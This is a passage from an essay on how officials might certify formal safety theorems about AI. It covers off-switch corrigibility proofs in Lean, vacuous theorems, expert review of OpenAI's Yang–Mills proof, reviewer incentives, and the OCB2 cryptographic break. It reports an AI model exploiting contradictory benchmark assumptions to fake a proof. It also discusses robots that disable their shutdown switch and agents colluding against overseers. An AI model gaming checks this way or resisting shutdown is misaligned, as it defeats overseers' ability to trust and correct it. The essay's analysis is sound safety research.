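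The main worry with a safety theorem is a loose definition of "safe", which would make the theorem easier to prove but the proof less reassuring. Even serious work can contain theorem statements that are too weak. Outside experts who examined OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, for example, found this problem in its first formal theorem.

### Three versions of one sentence

Suppose the laboratory announces that, in the off-switch game, its robot never resists shutdown. In the version of the game in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, acting includes disabling the switch, and deferring is called waiting. The human gets to reply only if the robot waits. Write `agent b` for the move the robot makes when its belief about U is b, and `value b m` for the average worth of move m to the human under that belief. Here is one way to put the announcement into Lean, leaving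 out the definitions and the proof:

```
theorem A (agent : Belief → Move)
    (best : NeverPicksWorse agent)
    (ties : ∀ b, value b act = value b wait → agent b ≠ act) :
    ∀ b, agent b ≠ act
```

The assumption `best` is that the robot never picks a move when another is worth more, and `ties` is that it doesn't act when waiting is worth exactly as much. The conclusion, on the last line, is that the robot never disables the switch, whatever it believes. Waiting is never worth less than acting, so the robot could act only in a tie, which `ties` rules out. Version A is faithful because disabling the switch is the only way to resist in this game.

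The second version is too weak:

```
theorem B (agent : Belief → Move) :
    ∀ b, agent b = wait → result (agent b) replyOff = shutDown
```

B means that if the robot waits and the human replies "off", the robot ends up shut down. This follows from the rules of the game and holds for every robot, including one that always disables the switch and so never gives the human a chance to reply. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses nearly the same condition to define a working off-switch. A press office might announce B as "whenever the human orders a shutdown, the robot shuts down", but that is a claim about the robot's behavior, and B only shows that the switch works if the robot leaves it on.

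In the third version, the laboratory doesn't want to specify what the robot does in a tie, so it assumes that ties never happen:

```
theorem C (agent : Belief → Move)
    (best : NeverPicksWorse agent)
    (gain : ∀ b, value b act < value b wait) :
    ∀ b, agent b ≠ act
```

C has the same conclusion as A, but its assumption `gain` is false, although it looks harmless. `gain` requires that the robot always expects to gain something by asking, whatever it believes. As in the first section, a robot that is certain U = +10 gains nothing by asking. C is therefore a vacuous theorem, true only because nothing can satisfy its assumptions. Lean would also accept a proof from the same assumptions that the robot always disables the switch.

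To guard against this, a certifier can ask for a non-vacuity witness, an object that meets all the assumptions at once, with a proof that it does. For A, the laboratory can offer a robot that always waits. For C, it would have to prove `gain`, and could not do so for the robot that is certain of +10. It could repair the theorem by restricting it to robots that are unsure whether U is positive or negative, such as the one in the first section that was 90% sure its action was good.

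A computer can check for vacuous theorems, but the check might miss C. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another. But the obvious proof of C does depend on the conclusion. It supposes that the robot acts, infers from `best` that acting is worth at least as much as waiting, and finds that this contradicts `gain`. This proof would fail to compile with the placeholder, so the check would not flag C. Requiring a witness catches C however it was proved.

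### Vacuous theorems in practice

Mei and Douglas built their check after such a theorem got past every AI judge they tried. They were translating an official American reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, and lists them in order of distance from the origin. The AI-written Lean version ordered them by real part instead, and Lean accepted its proof. No such list can exist, because some of the zeros have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none can come first.

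They also measured how often AI judges make mistakes. When GPT-5.5 judged 471 statements, mostly from this project, 15.7% of those it accepted were wrong. Combining AI judges with the vacuity check and numerical tests reduced this to 4.8%, but the combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements. Newer models may do better. A false alarm only requires a second reading, but one wrong statement in twenty accepted is too many if the decision to restart training depends on the answer. Human-led projects contain mistakes too. Experts reviewed the statements flagged among 617 from six research-level Lean projects and confirmed 205 defects, 184 of them translation errors.

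AI models can exploit such errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about an infinite repeating word, in which N is the shortest shift after which the word repeats. The Lean version also assumed that the word does not repeat after a shift of 0, but every word trivially does, so the assumptions were contradictory. A model derived the contradiction and used it to "prove" the result while Lean was working correctly.

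Sometimes a witness exists on paper, but nobody has written it in Lean. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain curved spaces must all belong to a known family, the Wolf spaces. Its partial Lean version has about 240,000 lines, with about 500 definitions of its own and up to 17 published results as assumptions. The team regards vacuity as the most important failure that compilation cannot rule out. The definitions might fit no space, or one of the published results might be false as written in Lean. The Wolf spaces are witnesses that would rule out the first possibility, but the team has not yet constructed them in Lean.

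The team had an AI agent spend several hours looking for false assumptions by trying to refute one or to prove more than should be provable. At the time, the formal version assumed 48 published results, and the agent found two that were wrong. One was a mistranslation, and the other was an error in the literature that the Lean code had copied correctly. The team fixed both and then proved most of the remaining results in Lean. Daura Serrano and colleagues still rank building the Wolf spaces above further reducing the number of assumptions. A certifier should probably do the same, since proving the assumptions would be wasted effort if nothing satisfied the definitions.

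### Empirical claims among the assumptions

A satisfiable assumption may still be false of the system in question. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) study AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code, and whether freezing the underlying model (its trained weights) limits how far such an agent can improve when it can still rewrite its scaffold (the tools, tests and prompts around the model). One result is that the agent's work levels off at a ceiling set by the frozen model. They checked the algebra in Lean, with no added axioms and no gaps.

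In the argument, the quality of the agent's work is a number from 0 to 1. If quality starts at 0.4 and can never exceed 0.9, later gains can total at most 0.5, so they have to shrink towards zero. Lean can confirm this easily. But the theorem assumes that the ceiling exists, meaning that no scaffold the model could build would raise quality above it. That is an empirical claim about AI agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the Lean check cannot cover "what matters most", their modelling assumptions. They also supply non-vacuity witnesses for several of their other results, but a witness for the ceiling could be any imaginary system that has one, so it would give a certifier no evidence about real agents.

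The list of axioms that Lean prints for a proof does not include such assumptions. If a laboratory makes "every trained robot defers" an assumption of the theorem instead of an axiom, the claim becomes part of the theorem's statement, and the list shows only Lean's usual axioms. Even version A contains such an assumption, in the technical-looking condition `NeverPicksWorse`. Because `value` measures worth to the human, this condition includes the assumption from the first section that the robot's goal is the human's good.

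Stating an unproved assumption in the theorem is still the honest approach, because readers can see it there. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does this. It studies programs that read one another's code before deciding whether to cooperate, as a model of AI agents colluding against their overseers. One of its results depends on an open question about the length of proofs, and the Lean theorem includes that dependence. The theorem would fail to match the announcement only if the announcement left the assumption out.

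### How much people have to read

Most of the code in a long Lean project has no effect on what its main theorem means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the code that does. The tool selects every item of the project's own code that appears in the theorem's statement, then every item those depend on for their meaning, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only in proofs, because Lean has already checked them. It also treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib as trusted, so readers can skip those too.

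How much reading the tool saves varies by project. One theorem about Brownian motion (the random jitter of a particle) depends on 227 items, of which people have to read 14. In three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the tool removed between 94% and 99% of the items on average. In a project on digital signatures that consists mostly of definitions, it removed only 27%, and for one theorem it left eight of nine items.

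A safety theorem would probably be more like the signature project. Mathlib already defines real numbers and averages, but the laboratory would have to write its own definitions of "overseer", "deception" and "shutdown", and a certifier would have to read all of them. Yanahama and Sannai argue that the theorem means what it should if every remaining item is correct, but somebody still has to decide whether each one is. In the classification of finite simple groups, the 5,600 lines of definitions are only about 2% of the imported code, and apparently nobody has read them carefully.

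### Who can read it

The reader needs to know both Lean and alignment, because some errors are visible only to someone who knows both. Kenneth Shum's *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which describes translating a probability textbook with the help of AI agents, identifies one source of such errors. Every function in Lean has to return something for every input, so even an average that doesn't exist gets a number, which in Mathlib is 0. Suppose a robot's belief gives so much weight to extreme harms that the average of U is minus infinity. Lean would then value the action at 0, the same as switching off. An alignment researcher might miss this because they don't know Lean's convention, and a Lean programmer might miss it because they don't think to ask about catastrophes.

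Mei and Douglas have one AI agent read the Lean code with the comments hidden and describe it in plain English, while a second compares that description with the original. A Lean specialist and an alignment researcher could share some of the work in the same way. This would probably expose version B, because the researcher would see that the description mentions only robots that wait. It might well miss the flaw in version C, since "a robot that always expects to gain by asking never disables the switch" sounds reasonable until somebody thinks of a robot with no doubts. The Fresnel theorem passed this test. A certifier therefore needs a witness and at least one reader who knows both subjects.

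Readers can also test a definition by writing a second version and proving the two equivalent. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which formalizes the standard theory of rational choice in Lean, splits one textbook axiom into two conditions and proves that together they are equivalent to the original. A laboratory could do the same for "resists shutdown" and have an outsider write the second definition.

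A certificate of faithfulness should name the readers, list the definitions they read, and include the witness. It should lapse if any of those definitions changes. Shum applies this rule to the textbook, where a reviewer has to start again if anyone later edits the source passage, the Lean statement, or a definition behind it.

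## What agreement among experts can settle

A certificate of faithfulness depends on the people who read the definitions, and most officials could check those readers' work only by asking other experts. Expert agreement means that people competent to judge a claim have examined it and say it is correct. Journals get a little of it through refereeing, in which an editor sends a paper to a few specialists, usually unpaid and anonymous, who advise on whether to publish. An appointed panel is a named group asked to answer a particular question. Nobody organises acceptance by a whole field, which develops as specialists read a proof, teach it and use the theorem in their own work until hardly anyone doubts it.

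### Why mathematicians believe proofs

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing and using it, rather than by checking a formal derivation. An author explains the idea to colleagues, and those who find it interesting read a draft. After publication, readers restate the proof in their own terms, look for simpler versions, generalise the theorem and use it to prove other things. Errors tends to surface during this process, because a false theorem eventually contradicts another result. Most published theorems get little of this attention, so nobody should be very sure of them.

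De Millo, Lipton and Perlis opposed a plan to prove computer programs correct. They expected that nobody would read, discuss or build on such long, dull proofs, and concluded that the proofs would deserve little confidence. That part of their argument is now out of date, because a proof assistant's kernel can check millions of lines that no person has read. But they also pointed out that what people want from a program is informal while its specification is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal too. That is still true, so human readers still have to judge whether a specification is faithful to what people want.

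This social process would do less to check a safety theorem than an ordinary one. Mathematicians can spend years using a new result before anything important depends on it. If officials restart training because of a theorem, they rely on it immediately, and the training run is the first use that could expose a mistake.

Experts can accept a flawed proof for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

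### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the usual grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees to review it, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

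After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway.

The referees' figure of 99% is hard to interpret. They were confident in the parts of the proof they had read and could not vouch for the rest. The figure was not an error rate for proofs of this kind, because there were no others. That level of confidence was enough to publish a theorem about sphere packing, but an official deciding whether to restart training would want to know which parts the referees had not checked, and a single percentage does not show this.

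Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, which took until 2014. The team found and repaired errors in the original text. The referees had been right about the theorem, but confirming it took sixteen years from Hales's announcement.

Specialists now often rely on a computer check to decide whether a proof is valid. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) responds to an AI proof about whether playing a game many times at once makes it much harder to win for players who share quantum entanglement. Yuen worked on the problem for a couple of years in graduate school, and presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct because the company reported a Lean version. Similarly, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that independent researchers and the Lean community confirmed November's proof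 of the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks, although some critics called the release rushed and the text hard to follow.

Accepting a proof because Lean has checked it is a sensible way to judge validity. But if a hundred mathematicians accept a proof for that reason, their agreement adds no evidence beyond Lean's check, and a soundness bug in Lean would mislead all of them. A certifier who cites expert agreement should therefore find out what each expert did before accepting the proof.

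### The abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture passed peer review but did not convince the field. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The radical of n, written rad(n), is the product of the different primes that divide n. For 1 + 8 = 9, rad(1 × 8 × 9) = 2 × 3 = 6, which is smaller than 9. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

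In 2012 Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that develop a new theory few outsiders could follow. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with him, and concluded that the proof of one step, Corollary 3.12, has a gap that no small change can fix. Mochizuki replied that they had treated some objects as identical when they have to be kept distinct in the theory.

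A journal published by Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. That year Scholze reviewed the published version for a database of mathematical papers and repeated the objection. Most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still don't accept the proof. In late 2025 Mochizuki took up the idea of formalising the theory in Lean, to settle whether it is correct without relying on anyone's reputation. A finished Lean proof would show whether the corollary follows from what comes before it, but the two sides could still disagree about whether the Lean definitions match the theory.

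Outsiders could learn very little from the proof's publication, which meant only that a few unnamed referees were satisfied. But the field's rejection of the proof also rests on fewer independent checks than it appears to. Most mathematicians who doubt it have not worked through its 500 pages. They trust Scholze and Stix, and they have noticed that nobody outside a small group has managed to explain the disputed step. That is a reasonable way to form a view. The objection carries weight because Scholze and Stix said exactly where they think the proof breaks, so anyone with enough training can examine that step.

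The same kind of dispute could arise over a laboratory's theorem, with the people who developed a new theory saying that its critics have not understood it. An official could not resolve the dispute by reading the papers, and a Lean proof would settle only whether the argument is valid.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the quantum version successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October 2026, along with two other results, and handled the release of each differently. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on interviews by The Verge, describes all three. OpenAI published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in every direction,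 and left mathematicians to organise their own reading of it. For a result in computer science, it planned to have a group of outside researchers explain the proof. It withheld the Yang–Mills proof and let outside experts decide how to release it.

OpenAI called these outside experts shepherds. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), each group was to understand and verify its proof, write an explanation that people could follow, check which earlier work the proof used, and decide how to publish the material. The five shepherds for Yang–Mills were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, with Gross, a Nobel laureate, as chair. Douglas, Gross and colleagues recall in their fourth public statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that OpenAI approached them with a claim they "had neither expected nor solicited".

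On 3 November Douglas and colleagues described how they were checking that the Lean code was faithful to the original problem and proof. They compared its definitions and problem statement with the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use, and compared the Lean proof with the prose version. They left checking the proof's validity to the computer. They found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

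So a small panel of the right people can find a weakness that no proof assistant would flag, and can do it in less than a month, which would fit within even the short kind of pause that Irving described. But these five had an advantage that alignment researchers lack. Physicists and mathematicians agreed decades ago on lists of properties that anything called a quantum field theory must have. The official description of the problem, which Jaffe and Witten wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, requires properties at least as strong as those on two such lists. A committee that thinks a theorem is too weak can use the lists to ask for a stronger one.

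Nobody has a list like that for corrigibility, and Soares, Thornley and their successors each ask for something different. Researchers who can't agree on a definition may still agree on most examples, so a panel could start a list by describing twenty imaginary robots and agreeing on which of them resist shutdown. It would then require the laboratory to prove that its definition sorts all twenty correctly. The weak version B in the last section would fail, because a robot that always disables its switch satisfies it.

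### The dispute over withholding the proof

Many researchers were annoyed that the committee kept the material to itself during the review. Some of the strongest objections came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), nine prominent mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies on releasing results. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board, but it is independent and unpaid. The day before OpenAI's announcement, it had advised companies not to show results to selected people first. According to IT之家, it warned that doing so uses the chosen researchers' prestige, gives some people better access than others, and risks biased selection and needless delay. It wanted companies to post results publicly with their formal proofs and to fund efforts to understand them.

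After the announcement, the group asked OpenAI to publish the physics proof immediately. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which by its own account was finished. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the group's conclusion that "there is no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". Edward Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem with Jaffe, belongs to the advisory group, so the two co-authors were now in bodies that disagreed about how to handle the solution.

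Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas, objected to OpenAI choosing the reviewers at all, arguing that large laboratories already have enough power. Karch suggested a selection procedure, then conceded that it would probably pick the same famous people. Karch also asked why OpenAI could not publish the proof and appoint an expert group at the same time. By early November the committee was promising to release the Lean code soon, but the 1,147 pages of prose would have to wait (Lausson 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

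On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held, with each item marked as unassessed. They still defended a short hold. They had concluded from the weak theorem and the missing credits that readers are better off getting a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish, and they noted that preprint servers already hold papers for a few days. But they conceded that the group that applies a delay policy should not also set it, and proposed that a professional society organise an open discussion. They will not delay anything until that happens.

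A certifier of a safety theorem could avoid most of this quarrel by letting the proof be published right away and delaying only the decision to rely on it. Officials need time between seeing a theorem and relying on it, and the public can read the proof during that time unless it describes something dangerous to copy. The five physicists could have done the same work in the same month with the proof already public, and someone outside the committee might have noticed the weak theorem sooner.

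A panel's reputation can also lend credibility to more than the panel approved. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of drawing legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring its first recommendation, which was not to try advanced mathematical problems on internal models. A laboratory applying to resume could likewise mention a respected panel it had consulted, whatever the panel had told it. Members can protect themselves by publishing their own statement of which claims they examined, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

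### Payment, secrecy and waiting

OpenAI's computer science result disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held belief that the time needed to solve certain puzzles with n yes-or-no unknowns always grows exponentially with n. The outside researchers reviewing it are unpaid and sign no secrecy agreements.

For a safety theorem, the second condition matters more. A favourable review is good evidence only if an unfavourable one would also have been published. Suppose ten experts examine a proof under agreements that let the laboratory approve what they publish. Seven find the proof convincing and three find a flaw, but the laboratory approves only the seven favourable reviews, so the public never learns of the flaw.

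Having reviewers refuse payment is less clearly an improvement. It removes an obvious conflict of interest, but reviewing a long proof takes months, and only people with another salary can afford to do it unpaid. In alignment research, an AI developer often pays that salary. A reviewer paid by someone with no stake in the outcome would probably be more independent than an unpaid reviewer employed by a developer.

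The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, relies on time instead. Under rules it adopted in 2018, it will consider a solution only after a recognised outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute's advisers then decide whether to appoint a committee to examine it in detail. (For its Navier–Stokes proof OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.)

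The abc dispute shows why the prize rules require acceptance as well as a delay. If the abc conjecture had been one of the seven prize problems, Mochizuki's proof would have passed the two-year mark in 2023, with most of the field still unconvinced. Waiting helps only if people read the proof in the meantime. A prize committee loses nothing by waiting, but every month of a halt costs the laboratories money and gives them a reason to press for a quick answer. A two-year wait might be possible under a treaty. During a pause of a few months, a certifier would have to find and pay readers, because interest in the theorem would not have time to spread by itself.

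### A small and divided field

Mathematics has tens of thousands of researchers, yet IT之家 reports that they struggled to keep up with OpenAI's October release. According to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, had already pointed out the burden that AI-written proofs place on reviewers.

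Alignment theory has far fewer people. Its new journal, Alignment Journal, pays its reviewers, adds a bonus for early reports, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. The summary helps a certifier, who can't tell from an ordinary journal's acceptance what the referees checked or what worried them. In late 2026 the journal's website listed four papers under review and invited readers to nominate themselves as reviewers. Two of the theorem papers still had neither of the two reviewers they needed, and a third had only one. If payment and a public appeal don't quickly attract two reviewers for an ordinary theorem, a certifier would have trouble finding five for a long one at short notice.

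The people who can judge such work tend to be the people who produce it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the off-switch paper, is a senior editor of the journal. Irving of Resolution and Tsimerman of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute are on its advisory board, and both organisations exist to produce theorems that the journal might publish. Paul Christiano is also on the advisory board. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment at OpenAI, and has recently joined OpenAI's board. Editors can step aside from individual papers, as Mochizuki did, but the field is so small that the colleague who takes over is likely to know the author and may have the same employer.

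*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper waiting for reviewers at Alignment Journal, contains a theorem that suggests a way to build a panel when nobody is neutral. The paper considers AI reviewers that each approve a proposal if it serves their own goals, and works out when their approval still protects the person they act for. If one refusal is enough to block a proposal, then, leaving aside a technical term, the person is safe exactly when her interest equals a sum of the reviewers' interests, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

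Agreement between two reviewers can show that a proposal won't make the public less safe if their other interests are opposed. Let s be how much restarting training would improve public safety, and m how much it would enrich AI developers. One reviewer owns shares in a developer and cares about s + m. Another works for an industry that AI threatens and cares about s − m. Their interests add up to 2s, so if both approve, s can't be negative. If the second reviewer is instead another shareholder, who cares about s + 2m, then m no longer cancels, and both may approve a proposal that makes the public less safe. For example, a proposal with s = −1 and m = 2 is worth 1 to the first shareholder and 3 to the second.

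If the rule tolerates one refusal, the condition must still hold after any one reviewer is removed. Having two reviewers of each kind is one way to ensure this. Real experts are not this simple, and some will report honestly against their own interest. Still, a certifier who can't find five people without a stake could look for five with stakes in different outcomes.

The field's deepest disagreements are more about how hard the problem is than about money. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records how they started. Each would state a belief he suspected the other did not share, and the other would hold a hand low or high to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment, or aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is beyond the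 reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled high disagreement.

Others in the field are just as far apart. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) finds most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He wrote the first version for colleagues at Anthropic and then posted it publicly, so being paid by a developer does not always make people optimistic in public. Pay may have more effect on who is in the field, since researchers who think nobody should build these systems are less likely to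 take a job building them.

These disagreements would not affect all four claims equally. Suppose Resolution proved that a certain way of using AI models to supervise other models works whenever training meets some condition. Yudkowsky and Irving could both accept the proof and, with some effort, could probably agree on whether the Lean statement matched the announcement. They would be much more likely to disagree about whether real training meets the condition and whether the conclusion is enough. Yudkowsky's opening claim was about institutions, so no theorem about training could fully answer it. If a certifier asked both men whether "the result holds," one would say yes and the other no. Asking them about each claim separately would show where they disagree.

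### "Broad scientific consensus"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. If a government wrote these conditions into a ban, someone would have to decide when they had been met, and the statement does not explain how.

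Agreement that a theorem is valid and faithful would not satisfy the condition, because "it will be done safely" is a prediction about what companies and governments will do with a system. Scientists would also have to agree on how those institutions will behave, and on whether the theorem applies and is sufficient. The field is most divided on applicability and sufficiency.

It is also unclear which scientists to count. Most people who publish on AI will have read nothing about the theorem and will follow someone they trust, as most number theorists have on the abc conjecture. Counting only alignment theorists would leave the decision to a few dozen people, many of whom work for the developers or for institutes that produce the theorems.

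Surveys measure opinion, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Whether a government that set a threshold of 7% found consensus would have depended on which question it used.

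Climate researchers have measured expert agreement by counting papers. John Cook and colleagues (2013) classified nearly 12,000 abstracts and found that 97% of those with a position on the cause of global warming attributed it to people. This method works for a subject with thousands of independent studies, but a new alignment theorem might have only two or three papers about it, all from the laboratory that proved it.

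It would be more useful to put a specific question to specific people about each claim:

| Claim | Whose agreement counts | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | People who checked the proof themselves, or ran independent kernels on it | Which steps or programs did you check, and on whose computer? |
| Faithfulness | Readers who know both Lean and alignment | Does the definition sort these example systems as you would? |
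| Applicability | People who train and study such systems, including some with no stake in the result | Which assumption is most likely to fail, and how likely is that? |
| Sufficiency | Risk analysts and the officials who ordered the halt | If the theorem is true of the system, which dangers remain? |

Experts could realistically agree on the first two rows, and the Yang–Mills review came close to such agreement within weeks. Agreement on the other two is much further off. Christiano, who has more reason than most to hope that OpenAI will succeed, told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The consensus that the statement requires did not exist at the end of 2026.

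A high percentage of agreement would not be enough on its own either. If nine experts in ten think a system is safe and the tenth thinks it will escape control, the vote matters less than whether the tenth can identify the assumption that fails. Scholze and Stix were only two people, but their objection to one corollary counted for more than a journal's acceptance. A certifier who reports broad agreement should also print the strongest remaining objection and name anyone who has answered it.

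## What attempts to break a result can show

Adversarial review is review by people or machines that gain something by finding a flaw, whereas referees usually have no such incentive. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives several reasons why referees miss errors in cryptography papers. Conferences set tight deadlines, authors put their proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read, and recognition goes to people who write papers, so most researchers would rather write their own than review others'. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies from outside cryptography in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended publication.

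Cryptographers do have a reason to attack published work, because a researcher can become known for publishing an attack that breaks a prominent scheme. Their theorems also resemble the laboratory's, typically taking the form "if a certain mathematical problem is hard, then no attacker can read or forge messages." Cryptography therefore has the longest record of what happens when people try to break results that others have called proved.

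### OCB2

In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method of authenticated encryption, with a proof that it was secure. Authenticated encryption hides a message from anyone who lacks the secret key and adds a short tag that lets the recipient tell whether someone has altered the message. OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009.

Researchers studied the OCB family closely. They found some attacks that needed about 300 billion gigabytes of data encrypted under one key, and others that worked only if users broke the rules for using the scheme. None of these attacks contradicted the proof. Two other cryptographers published a further security argument that covered OCB2 and relied on weaker assumptions.

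Then, in the autumn of 2018, Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge a message with a few trivial operations. OCB2 cuts a message into blocks of 128 bits and scrambles them with a cipher E, which depends on the key. It also uses a secret mask for each position, m₁, m₂ and so on, which depends on the key and on a one-time number sent with the message. The symbol ⊕ stands for comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ, so combining a string with itself cancels it out. In simplified form, OCB2 works like this:

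- An ordinary block M in position i becomes E(M ⊕ mᵢ) ⊕ mᵢ, with the mask on both sides of the cipher.
- The last block M becomes M ⊕ E(z ⊕ mᵢ), where z is a code for the block's length. Here the mask is only on the inside.
- A message that consists of one full block M gets the tag E(M ⊕ m₁ ⊕ m₂).

The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is z and whose second is any known M₂. The result is C₁ = E(z ⊕ m₁) ⊕ m₁ and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(z ⊕ m₂).
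2. The attacker sends the recipient the single block C₁ ⊕ z with the same one-time number. As its tag, the attacker uses M₂ ⊕ C₂, which equals E(z ⊕ m₂).
3. The recipient treats this block as the last one, and so decrypts it by combining it with E(z ⊕ m₁). Most of the terms cancel, leaving z ⊕ m₁.
4. The recipient computes the tag this message should have, E(z ⊕ m₁ ⊕ m₁ ⊕ m₂) = E(z ⊕ m₂). It matches, so the recipient accepts a message that the sender never wrote.

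The 2004 proof had two parts. The first showed that the masked cipher behaves like an ideal one, provided that nobody uses the same position both with the input and output masked and with only the input masked. The second showed that OCB2 would be secure if it were built from an ideal masked cipher. In combining the two parts, Rogaway overlooked that an attacker can make OCB2 violate the condition he had stated. In the attack, the sender treats position 1 as an ordinary block, while the recipient treats it as the last block.

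Inoue and Minematsu found their attack on OCB2 by accident. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, a later joint paper (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), reports that the two were rereading the proofs for educational purposes when they found what looked like a tiny flaw. They believed OCB2 was secure, so they tried several times to repair the proof before they realised that they had an attack. Within three weeks of the attack's publication, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had extended it to reading encrypted messages.

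On 7 January, about ten weeks after the first report, the committee in charge of the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that nobody should use OCB2 any longer. The new edition, ISO (2020), leaves it out. But dropping OCB2 from the standard does not remove it from products. Inoue and colleagues could not easily tell which products used it and were now open to attack, because good encryption looks like random data. A certifier who withdraws a certificate after training has restarted would have a similar problem, because copies of the system might already be in use.

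The repair is to put the mask on both sides for the last block too, which makes OCB2 provably secure and takes only one extra ⊕. The attack does not work on the successor, OCB3, which Rogaway had been recommending for years, according to the cryptographer Bernstein (2018). Bernstein still found the OCB2 story "terrifying". OCB3's proof later turned out to have a gap too. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) traces a loss of security with short nonces (one-time numbers) to a condition that the proof used without stating it.

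### RSA-OAEP

A proof can also fail when its conclusion is true. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of mixing a message with random data before encrypting it. It became the industry standard for encrypting with the RSA cipher. Cryptographers widely believed that the 1994 paper had proved OAEP secure against an attacker who can get other messages decrypted at will.

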